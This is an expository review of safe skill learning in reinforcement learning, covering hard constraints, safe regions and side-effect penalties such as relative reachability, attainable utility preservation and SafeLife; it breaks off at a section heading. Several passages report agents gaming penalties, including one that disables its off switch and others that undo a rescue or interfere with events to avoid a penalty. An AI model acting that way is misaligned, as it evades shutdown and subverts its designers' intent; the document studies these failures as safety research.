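# Learning skills that satisfy hard safety constraints while minimising side effects in reinforcement learning

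## Skills, hard limits and side effects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Usually a designer supplies the reward for one task and the agent learns that task. In skill learning, the agent first practises a collection of reusable behaviours, such as walking in some direction or picking up a tool, and only later receives a task, which it solves by choosing among them. During this practice, nobody has told the agent which outcomes matter, so the training signal may reward knocking over a cup of coffee as much as moving a wrench. Research on safe skills tries to add limits that no skill may ever break, and some incentive to avoid changes the skill doesn't require.

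The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π(a | s) is a rule for acting: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

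E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In many problems, the state is a list of state variables, s = (s¹, …, sᴺ). *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) uses this "factored" model. For a robot at a table, one variable might record the gripper's position and another whether a cup is upright. Without this division, there is no simple way to express that a skill changed one thing and left another alone.

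A skill is a learned behaviour that lasts several steps. It has an initiation set (the states in which it may start), a policy, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping at each point. Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced this scheme in 1999 under the name "options", which many papers still use. Colaço Carr and colleagues let the policy and termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the skill began, so a skill can be set to stop after twenty steps. Each skill has a label z, and often a single neural network implements all the skills, taking the label as an extra input.

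Learning runs in two phases. In the first, the agent has no task. It draws a label, follows that skill, and receives a skill reward that depends on the label and the states the skill reached. In the second, the agent is given a downstream task with its own reward and learns which skill to run when. One simpler use is to take the skill that scores best on the task and train it further, as Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) also did in *Diversity is All You Need*.

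In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) gave a partial answer to whether skills learned without knowledge of a task should help with it. For environments with finitely many states, they proved that three common ways of scoring how well an agent reaches goals each have a matching measure of skill diversity. More diverse skills, by the matching measure, let the agent's behaviour respond more strongly to the goal it receives. Skills that suit one kind of scoring may suit another badly. For example, an agent that must cross a river might jump, with an 8% chance of success, or take the slower route over a bridge, and the better choice depends on whether the scoring favours speed or reliability.

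### How skill rewards work

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), trained a second model alongside the skills. This model, the discriminator d, takes the states where a skill began and ended and guesses which skill was running. The skill reward is

r = log d(z | s₀, s′) − log p(z)

where s′ is the final state and p(z) is the probability with which the agent drew label z in the first place. On average this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the final state, a measure of how much the ending reveals about the skill.

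In the grid world experiment with 30 skills, each label had probability 1/30, so the second term contributes log 30, about 3.4. A confident, correct guess brings the first term close to zero, leaving a reward of about 3.4. A discriminator that can do no better than chance gives a reward of zero, and a confident wrong guess gives a large negative reward. The skills can therefore score well on average only by ending in places that the discriminator can tell apart, and each skill learned to travel to its own patch of the grid.

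DIAYN, the method in *Diversity is All You Need*, pays at every step of the skill:

r = log d(z | sₜ) − log p(z)

It draws all labels equally often and adds a bonus for acting as randomly as possible. The bonus pushes skills apart, because two noisy skills in neighbouring regions would enter each other's states and become harder for the discriminator to distinguish. With no task reward, a simulated running robot called the half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over.

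However, an agent can easily make its skills distinguishable to a discriminator without moving far. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (LSD), pointed out that mutual information does not depend on distance. If a slight difference in a joint angle already identifies the skill, the agent gains nothing by moving further. When they ran a version of DIAYN with continuous labels on a simulated ant, the ant learned to hold different postures on the spot. Eysenbach and colleagues' ant had walked and jumped along curved paths, so the outcome depends a good deal on the set-up.

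LSD drops the discriminator. It learns a representation φ, which turns each state into a vector, treats z as a direction, and pays for movement in that direction:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s₀)) · z, where ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when the change in φ is long and points in the same direction as z. The side condition prevents training from inflating the values of φ while the agent stands still, because it requires any large change in φ to come with a change in the state at least as large. The reward also splits into a reward for each step, (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z, which ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms handle more easily than a single reward at the end.

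*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) kept the inner product but measured the distance between two states by the fewest steps needed to get from one to the other, which also makes sense when the states are camera images. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) addressed another problem with straight-line distance. Because that distance treats all state variables alike, a robot arm can collect its reward by moving its gripper and ignoring the object in front of it. The paper's method gives more reward for changes that the current skills rarely produce, and with it the arm learned to push the object around.

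None of these rewards includes a term for harm, and several encourage behaviour that tends to accompany it. When skills have a fixed number of steps, LSD and METRA reward getting further, and therefore moving faster. The controllability-aware version gives extra reward for disturbing objects that usually stay still. Even a discriminator can use any lasting change to the environment to tell skills apart, such as whether a skill leaves a cup upright or tips it over.

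In a partial exception, Gregor and colleagues also built a grid in which a wrong move sent the agent to a corner it could rarely leave, and the VIC skills learned to avoid that mistake. One reason is that VIC rewards skills the discriminator can tell apart, which is difficult when they end in the same corner. The reward would not discourage crashes in general, since skills that each crashed in a recognisably different place would still earn full reward.

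### Three meanings of "safe"

In most work on safe reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the return subject to a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to formulate that constraint. Much of the confusion over what a "safe" agent guarantees comes from mixing up three kinds of constraint.

The most popular is the expected-cost constraint. The designer adds a cost c to the model, for instance 1 for every unsafe step and 0 for every other, and requires

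E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ ξ

for some budget ξ. A Markov decision process with a safety constraint attached is a constrained Markov decision process, and the expected-cost form is so common that many papers use the name for that form alone. The appeal is practical. Total cost has the same mathematical shape as the return, so an algorithm can subtract the cost, times an adjustable weight, from the reward and carry on much as before.

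A limit on average damage still allows very bad episodes, as an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows. The agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and stop. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units. If only the expected damage must stay at or below 5, the best policy in the example goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Average damage is still 5, but a sixth of episodes end with no damage, about a third with more than 5 units, and roughly one in seven with more than 10.

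A bound on the probability of failure asks whether an episode contained any unsafe step at all, and requires the chance of that to stay below ξ. One inequality connects it to expected cost:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

Every failed episode adds at least 1 to the count of unsafe steps, so an expected count of at most 0.01 per episode, without discounting, keeps failures to at most one episode in a hundred. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this relation. For episodes of T + 1 steps and a tolerated failure probability δ, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1). If the expected total is zero or less, the probability of failure is at most δ, with a small error when the discount factor γ is below 1. However, a policy can meet the limit on failure probability and still exceed the expected-cost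 budget. For example, a policy that fails once in a hundred episodes, and then stays in danger for fifty steps, has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.5, which exceeds a budget of 0.01.

A hard limit must hold at every step with probability 1. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) formulates the problem as maximising the return subject to sₜ lying in the set of admissible states for every t. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank safety guarantees by strength, with hard limits first and probabilistic limits second. The lowest level, at which safety is only encouraged, includes both expected-cost constraints and ordinary penalties.

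In practice, a method that limits expected cost can still break safety constraints often. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) trained eight methods on simulated robots that had to reach goals under explicit safety constraints. Towards the end of training, Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known expected-cost method, still broke the constraint in about 50% of episodes on the PointGoal task and 47% on CarGoal. Their own method, which estimates long-run safety, broke it in 4.9% and 0.5% of episodes, respectively.

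The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which limits average cost rather than preventing violations in every episode. A violation rate of 4.9% is still far from a hard limit. A third method, FRI, also estimates which states stay safe in the long run. It broke the constraint in 4.8% of episodes on PointGoal but in 84% on a task with a racing car, so estimating long-run safety evidently does not guarantee that a method will satisfy the constraint.

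### Safe now and safe from now on

A hard limit on the present state is not enough, because an agent can satisfy it now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall and can only brake. At speed v, with braking of a metres per second squared, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 5 m/s². If the car is 8 metres from the wall, it has not yet broken any limit, but even under full braking it will hit the wall about a second later at roughly 4.5 m/s.

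The safe region is the set of states from which some way of acting will keep satisfying every hard limit. For the car, these are the states whose speed v and distance d satisfy v² ≤ 2ad, the condition that *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses for its own braking task. The car at 8 metres is outside this region, but would have been just inside it at 8.9 m/s.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows how a controller can reach a state from which a crash is inevitable. In its example, a controller that had to avoid a wall planned five steps ahead and checked only that no state in the plan broke the safety limit. Far from the wall, every plan passed this check, so the controller pursued its objective. By the time the wall appeared in the plan, the controller was too close to avoid a crash, even though it braked as hard as it could.

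Which states are safe also depends on the policy. Each policy has a feasible set, the states from which it never breaks a limit. The safe region is the largest feasible set that any policy achieves. Yang and colleagues trained a braking policy whose feasible set grew during training. After 50 training steps, the policy ran into the obstacle from a starting state that it handled properly after 10,000 steps.

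Uncertainty about the system's dynamics also shrinks the region. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) studies a vehicle whose braking strength is known only to within a range. If the car in the example might brake at only 4 m/s², it has to allow 12.5 metres to stop.

For a robot with dozens of joints nobody can write the boundary down, and the agent has to estimate it. Hao and colleagues do this with a function F that obeys a one-step rule:

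F(s) = u(s) + γ(1 − u(s)) · E[F(next state)]

Here u(s) measures how badly state s breaks the limits, from 0 (no violation) to nearly 1. In the simplest case, where u is either 0 or 1 and nothing is random, F equals γ raised to the number of steps before the first violation. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a crash is ten steps away, F is about 0.35. F is zero exactly when the policy never breaks a limit. A learned estimate of future danger like this one is called a safety critic.

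In the braking test, the method stopped in time from all 15 starting states, with a cost about 1% above the optimum. Three of the four expected-cost methods failed to stop in time from at least one starting state. The fourth always stopped in time, but its cost was 39% above the optimum.

Designers can enforce a known boundary outside the reward. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) does this for driving skills. Its rule compares the stopping distances of two cars, one behind the other, and requires that a minimum gap would remain if both braked fully. If both brake at 5 m/s², a follower at 30 m/s needs 27.5 metres more to stop than a leader at 25 m/s, so the gap must exceed 27.5 metres plus the minimum. A safety filter, which replaces an action that would take the agent out of the safe region, also relies on a known boundary.

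### Side effects are a different matter

A side effect is a change to a state variable that the skill did not need to change. For example, a robot might knock something over while picking up a tool. Colaço Carr and colleagues give each skill a set of target variables and measure its side effects as the expected number of other variables whose values at the end differ from their values at the start.

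A side effect differs from a broken limit in several ways. First, somebody has to write each limit down, but nobody can list every object in a kitchen that ought to stay where it is, and task descriptions usually mention only the few variables that the task is about. Avoiding side effects therefore has to work by default, with everything off the target list treated as something to leave alone.

Side effects also differ from hard limits in that they can't always be forbidden outright. In MudWorld, a small test environment from Colaço Carr and colleagues, the agent can't collect the treasure without getting muddy. The two state variables are entangled, meaning changes in one are correlated with changes in the other. Here the dependence runs one way, since the agent can get muddy without collecting the treasure. If a designer made "stay clean" a hard limit, no skill could collect the treasure.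 The opposite mistake is to turn a real limit into a penalty, because the agent will then break the limit whenever it gains more than it loses. For example, an agent that loses 10 points for a collision and gains 11 for arriving sooner will collide if that gets it there sooner.

Hard limits and side effects also differ in timing. A limit applies at every step, whereas this definition of side effects compares only the beginning and the end. A robot that swings a full glass over somebody's head and puts it back has caused no side effect, though it may well have broken a limit. If it leaves a cupboard open, it has caused a side effect without breaking a limit. The count also ignores severity, so a shattered vase and a shifted chair each add one. In training, a weighted penalty can correct for this. A focused skill reward gives credit for changes to the target variables and subtracts such a penalty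 for changes to the others.

### What a safe skill has to do

Put together, these definitions give four requirements.

1. The skill changes its target variables, reliably and in a way that distinguishes it from other skills.
2. It keeps every hard limit at every step along its path, including the steps on which it is still learning if the agent trains on a real machine.
3. By the time it ends, it has changed as little else as the target allows.
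4. It remains safe when the agent runs it before or after other skills.

The skill rewards of VIC, DIAYN, LSD and METRA address only the first requirement. The fourth is easy to overlook because a skill can meet the other three in isolation and still fail it. Suppose one driving skill ends 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. Full braking needs 10 metres, so the car is still in the safe region. The agent then picks a second skill, a gentle stop at 2.5 m/s². This skill works when it has 20 metres to stop, but here it has only 12, so the car hits the wall.

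To prevent this, each skill has to end inside the safe region, and the next skill may start only in states from which its policy stays within the limits. The initiation set is the natural place to record that starting condition. But the skill-learning methods that Colaço Carr and colleagues build on let every skill start in every state, so the definition of the gentle stop allows the agent to choose it at 12 metres.

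## Penalties for side effects in single-task learning

Research on side effects began with agents that had only one task. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that saves time. Since a designer can't write a rule for every object in the room, the paper proposed penalising "change to the environment" in general, or limiting how much the agent may change. Its rationale was that people may already have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good.

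The main methods date from 2018 to 2020 and are no longer current. Researchers tested them in small simulated worlds with the learning algorithms of the time, so the scores are weak evidence of how an agent trained today would behave. But the difficulties they found in defining a side effect remain, and a designer who adds a side-effect penalty to a skill will face them too.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalised reward as

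r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and the weight β sets how heavily that deviation is penalised. They preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks, such as making an omelette, need irreversible changes. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps. Because a penalty allows such trade-offs, it is unsuitable for hard limits, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also points out.

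### Relative reachability

The obvious measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. But a penalty based on this measure reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. A test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) shows the effect. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent could push it back later. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because after pushing the box back the agent would be on the other side of it. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with this penalty pushed the box into the corner, just as an agent with no penalty did.

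Their replacement, relative reachability, looks at every state the agent might want to get to. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y and the maximum runs over all policies. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

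where |S| is the number of states.

Suppose there are ten states, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. With γ = 1, reachability depends only on whether the agent can get to a state at all. The penalty is 0.2 if pushing the box sideways cuts off two states, and 0.7 if pushing it into the corner cuts off seven. With γ = 0.9, delays also add to the penalty. A state that was two steps away and is now five steps away adds (0.81 − 0.59)/10, or about 0.02.

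In the box test, this penalty made the agent take the longer route. However, the exact calculation requires working out how reachable each state is from every other. A thousand states give a million pairs, so the method is practical only in very small environments.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at what the agent could achieve rather than where it could go. In attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. For each one, the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could earn on that goal by taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

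R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

For example, suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing. Driving across a flower bed would change those values to 7 and 7. The changes add up to 4 and the original values to 16, so the fraction is 0.25. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.17. The agent would still drive across the flower bed for an immediate reward of 1, but not for 0.1.

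The auxiliary goals need not relate to what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random, and in the box test five were enough to keep the box out of the corner. Their explanation is that breaking or jamming something interferes with many goals at once, probably including the ones nobody wrote down.

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The reason for penalising gains comes from a test in which an off switch ended the episode after two steps unless the agent disabled it. Relative reachability does not penalise disabling the switch, because staying on makes no state harder to reach, and an agent using it disabled the switch. An agent that planned ahead with attainable utility preservation left the switch alone. However, Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising gains can also discourage improvements.

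A simpler agent, which compared actions only one step ahead, failed the same test. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch one step later, so doing nothing and disabling the switch now look almost equally good for staying on. With γ = 0.996, the one-step comparison gives a difference of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250. To detect delayed effects, the agent has to simulate several steps of inaction after each action, which requires a model of its environment.

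### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. The penalty then covers everything that has changed since, including changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the dish makes many states unreachable, so agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took it off the belt to keep the customer from eating it. Colaço Carr and colleagues' penalty on skills compares a skill's last state with its first, so it has the same weakness in environments that change on their own.

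Comparing with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start seems fairer. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. This baseline goes wrong when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so under most versions of the penalty the intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. To avoid this penalty, the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

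Turner and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalised once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But if it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling one step later, so its breaking is part of the new baseline. Simulating the future after each action catches that case but misses others. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens its front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so it has no incentive to close the door.

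Doing nothing can also be the most dangerous option. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash, so a penalty measured against the crash would not count coffee spilled in the car as a side effect.

The 2020 paper went back to measuring from the start, as part of a new method. The agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some randomly chosen state. For one such task the reward is proportional to

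E[γ^max(N, N′)]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs from its current state, and N′ is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. If N is 3 and N′ is 5, the agent gets γ⁵, so being closer than the baseline earns nothing extra. If inaction would have made the task impossible, the agent gets nothing either way, which removes its reason to save the sushi.

On small grids, the exact version of this method avoided both side effects and interference with the sushi. On the largest grid, only a neural network approximation was feasible. It caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

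Krakovna and colleagues also showed that in a world without randomness, the future-task reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability measured against doing nothing from the start. With that combination, the agent had put the vase back on the belt. None of the four kinds of grid in the 2020 paper tested for this behaviour, so the problem may well remain.

All these baselines treat some existing or default situation as acceptable, even when it isn't. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid in which a person is trapped in a vat and the agent can free them only by smashing it. In one layout, the vat stood on the shortest route to the agent's goal, so an ordinary agent smashed it and rescued the person 98.7% of the time. With a side-effect penalty, the agent almost always left the vat intact,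 and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Also adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%.

### SafeLife

The early test grids were tiny and usually had one object the agent could break. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays as it is. The agent walks around the grid and adds or removes live cells next to it. It earns three points for each new live cell in a marked area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the score, and a careless agent destroys them on its way. In some levels, "spawners" keep producing yellow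 cells at random.

SafeLife measures side effects by running each level with and without the agent. It then lets both grids continue for 1,000 steps and records how often each cell is alive. The side-effect score is the smallest total penalty for turning one record into the other. The penalty is tanh(x/5) for moving a live cell by x squares, which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five, and 1 for a cell that has appeared or vanished.

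Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, first without a penalty and then with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows the agents' average results as percentages of the maximum possible on each level.

| Task | Charge per changed cell | Task performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
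| Build patterns, no spawners | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Remove red cells, no spawners | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| | 2 | 53% | 10% |
| Remove red cells, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1% |

Without spawners, a moderate penalty reduced the damage and lowered performance slightly, while a heavier one made the agent much less useful. With spawners, the starting-state baseline failed much as it had in the sushi restaurant. At a penalty of 0.5, the agent destroyed new yellow cells to return the grid to its original state, and disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 9% to 91%. At 1.5, the agent did almost nothing. In levels where the only task was to reach the exit, a penalty of just 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% and didn't reduce the damage.

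Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, which made learning values for many random goals impractical, so they used only one goal. They trained a network to compress each view of the grid into a single number and used that number as the auxiliary reward.

On the easiest building task, the agent trained with the method caused 27.8% as many side effects as an agent without a penalty. With more green cells on the grid, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward than the unpenalised agent. With spawners, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. When the task was to remove red cells, the method reduced side effects by only a quarter. A simple penalty for changed cells did better on that task, because the agent causes most of the changes in a level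 without spawners. With spawners, the agent trained with this simple penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

These results are encouraging, but Turner and colleagues measured them on the same levels the agents had trained on, usually eight. When agents trained on more levels, side effects tended to increase but stayed below those of the unpenalised agent. Turner and colleagues also couldn't explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, even though extra goals had helped in the small grids.

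Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, gave the job of avoiding side effects to a second agent. This "safe agent" has no task and learns only from a side-effect signal that SafeLife provides at every step. The main agent then minimises

task loss + β · distance between the two agents' action probabilities

If the safe agent would almost never step left in some state, the main agent is penalised for stepping left there often. Since the safe agent has no information about the task, it can guide other main agents without retraining. Miret and colleagues trained a safe agent alongside an agent removing red cells in still levels, then used the same safe agent to guide an agent building patterns in changing levels.

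On 100 levels that the agents had not seen in training, the reused safe agents did about as well as the ordinary penalty on side effects, and as well or better on the task. The difference was clearest when the task was to remove red cells from changing levels, where the agent with the ordinary penalty caused few side effects because it did very little, while every agent with a safe partner learned the task. The authors picked the weights they judged to give the best trade-off, so the comparison is loose. The safe agent also needs a side-effect signal to learn from, so the method reuses a definition of side effects across tasks but doesn't supply one. In principle, one safe agent could guide a collection of skills in the same way, but the experiments covered only separate tasks.

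### Setting the penalty weight

In all these methods, the designer has to choose the penalty's weight. If it is too low, the agent does damage, and if it is too high, the agent stops acting. In an extreme case from *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced success to zero in every run. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. This is fine in a test grid, but a designer who could already score those preferences would have little need for a general penalty. Some newer methods also leave the choice to the designer. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference action, and the designer sets the weight and either the reference action or a policy that determines it.

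Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself while the agent is running. At each step the agent picks the available action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

U is the agent's own estimate of how good the action is, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as staying put. The scores qᵢ come from several "overseers", which can be learned values, as in attainable utility preservation, or any other way of rating an action. After acting, the agent observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the weight:

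λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each violation raises the weight by 0.095 and each safe step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe steps therefore cancel one violation, which is a violation rate of one in twenty.

The guarantee is a bound on the average loss over the first T steps:

average loss ≤ α + ( (λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / T

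where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_safe is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. If λ₀ = 0 and λ_safe = 2, the second term in the example is 21/T. The bound is then 26% after 100 steps and 5.2% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of states, even one chosen by an adversary, but it rests on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The baseline action is available in every state and never causes a loss.
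- At least one overseer scores each alternative differently from the baseline action.
- The starting weight is at most λ_safe + η.
- The agent observes each loss exactly and immediately. With random errors that average out to zero, or with delays of limited length, a slightly weaker bound still holds.

The bound limits the average rate of violations, so it does not guarantee that any single step is safe. At a target of 5%, an agent can commit around 500 violations in 10,000 steps, and they can come in clusters. A thousand consecutive safe steps lower the weight by 5, after which, in the worst case, the agent could commit more than fifty violations in succession before the weight recovered. Overman and Bayati write that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. It also controls only losses that somebody has defined and can observe, so it gives no guarantee against unmeasured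 kinds of damage.

They compared the method with a fixed weight on a grid where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent does harm if its next cell contains an animal. The agent that adjusted its weight earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent 62, at nearly the same violation rate (22.9% against 22.5%). In sample runs, the adjusting agent did less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when it explored almost twice as many cells. The baseline action was to stay put, but animals can appear in the agent's own cell, so the experiment may not meet the assumption that the baseline action never causes a loss.

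## Focused skill discovery in three gridworlds

An agent that learns a single task has no list of what it should change, so the penalties of 2018 to 2020 had to apply to the state as a whole. The simple penalty in SafeLife applied to every changed cell, including those the task required the agent to fill. A skill can come with a list of what to change, namely its target variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues trained skills with focused rewards in three gridworlds, and the approach worked very well. Whether it would work for a robot in a kitchen depends largely on who chooses the target variables, and how.

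### The focused skill reward

A skill's set of target variables, V, must contain at least one state variable and leave out at least one, since otherwise the skill would have nothing to leave alone. If the skill starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T, its side effects are

E[ number of variables j outside V for which s_Tʲ ≠ s₀ʲ ]

For example, a fetching skill that tips over a cup one time in ten and moves a chair one time in five causes 0.3 side effects on average.

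Training uses a penalty ℓ in place of this count. It can be any function that is zero when all the non-target variables end where they started, and positive when any of them doesn't. The focused skill reward is then

r(z, h) = Σ_{i∈V} rᵢ(z, hⁱ) − ℓ(h)

Here z is the skill's label, h is the history since the skill began, and hⁱ is the history of variable i alone. Each rᵢ is an existing skill reward computed only from variable i.

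Any skill reward can serve as rᵢ, and Colaço Carr and colleagues tried VIC, DIAYN and LSD. Where VIC has one discriminator for the whole state, the focused version has a separate one, dᵢ, for each target variable, which receives only that variable's first and last values:

r = Σ_{i∈V} [ log dᵢ(z | s₀ⁱ, s_Tⁱ) − log p(z) ] − ℓ(s₀, s_T)

So a skill whose target is a wrench gains nothing by ending in an unusual corner of the room. In the focused version of DIAYN, the penalty applies at every step, like the rest of the reward:

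rₜ = Σ_{i∈V} [ log dᵢ(z | sₜⁱ) − log p(z) ] − ℓ(s₀, sₜ)

The focused version of LSD replaces the single representation φ with one φᵢ for each target variable, under the same condition that φᵢ may not change by more than the variable itself does:

r = Σ_{i∈V} (φᵢ(s_Tⁱ) − φᵢ(s₀ⁱ)) · z − ℓ(s₀, s_T)

The published formula has the two φᵢ terms in the opposite order, which looks like a slip. It would make no practical difference, because −φᵢ satisfies the same condition as φᵢ.

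For the penalty, the experiments measured how far each non-target variable had moved, as a fraction of the furthest it could move:

ℓ = λ · √( Σ_{j∉V} ( ‖s_Tʲ − s₀ʲ‖ / mⱼ )² )

where mⱼ is the largest distance between any two values of variable j. The weight λ was 10 for VIC and DIAYN (an appendix gives 4) and 2 for LSD.

The experiments used 16 equally likely labels, so in focused VIC a skill that its discriminator always recognises earns log 16, about 2.8. If the skill's target is a tool, the agent's own position is a non-target variable, so changing it is penalised. An agent that walks halfway across the map, picks up the tool and stops there incurs a penalty of 5 and ends with −2.2. If it carries the tool back to its starting cell, it keeps the full 2.8. The agent accordingly learned skills in which it collected an object and then walked back to where it had started. This also makes the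 skills easy to chain, because the agent can fetch the wrench and then the hammer without the first trip interfering with the second.

Because of the square root, the penalty grows more slowly than the number of side effects. With λ = 10, the penalty is 10 for one destroyed plant, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three, so the third adds only 3.2. This flaw was worse in penalties based on reversibility.

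One episode of focused VIC runs as follows.

1. The agent starts in a random state s₀ and draws a label z.
2. It follows that skill's policy until the skill ends, in state s_T.
3. For each target variable of the skill, it updates that variable's discriminator with the first value, the last value and the label. The other discriminators learn nothing from the episode.
4. It computes the focused reward from s₀ and s_T.
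5. It adjusts the skill's policy to earn more of this reward.
6. It may then start to draw the more rewarding labels more often, though in the experiments all labels stayed equally likely.

No step of this loop prevents damage during training. The agent finds out that trampling a plant is costly by trampling some.

### DUSDi and the coffee cup

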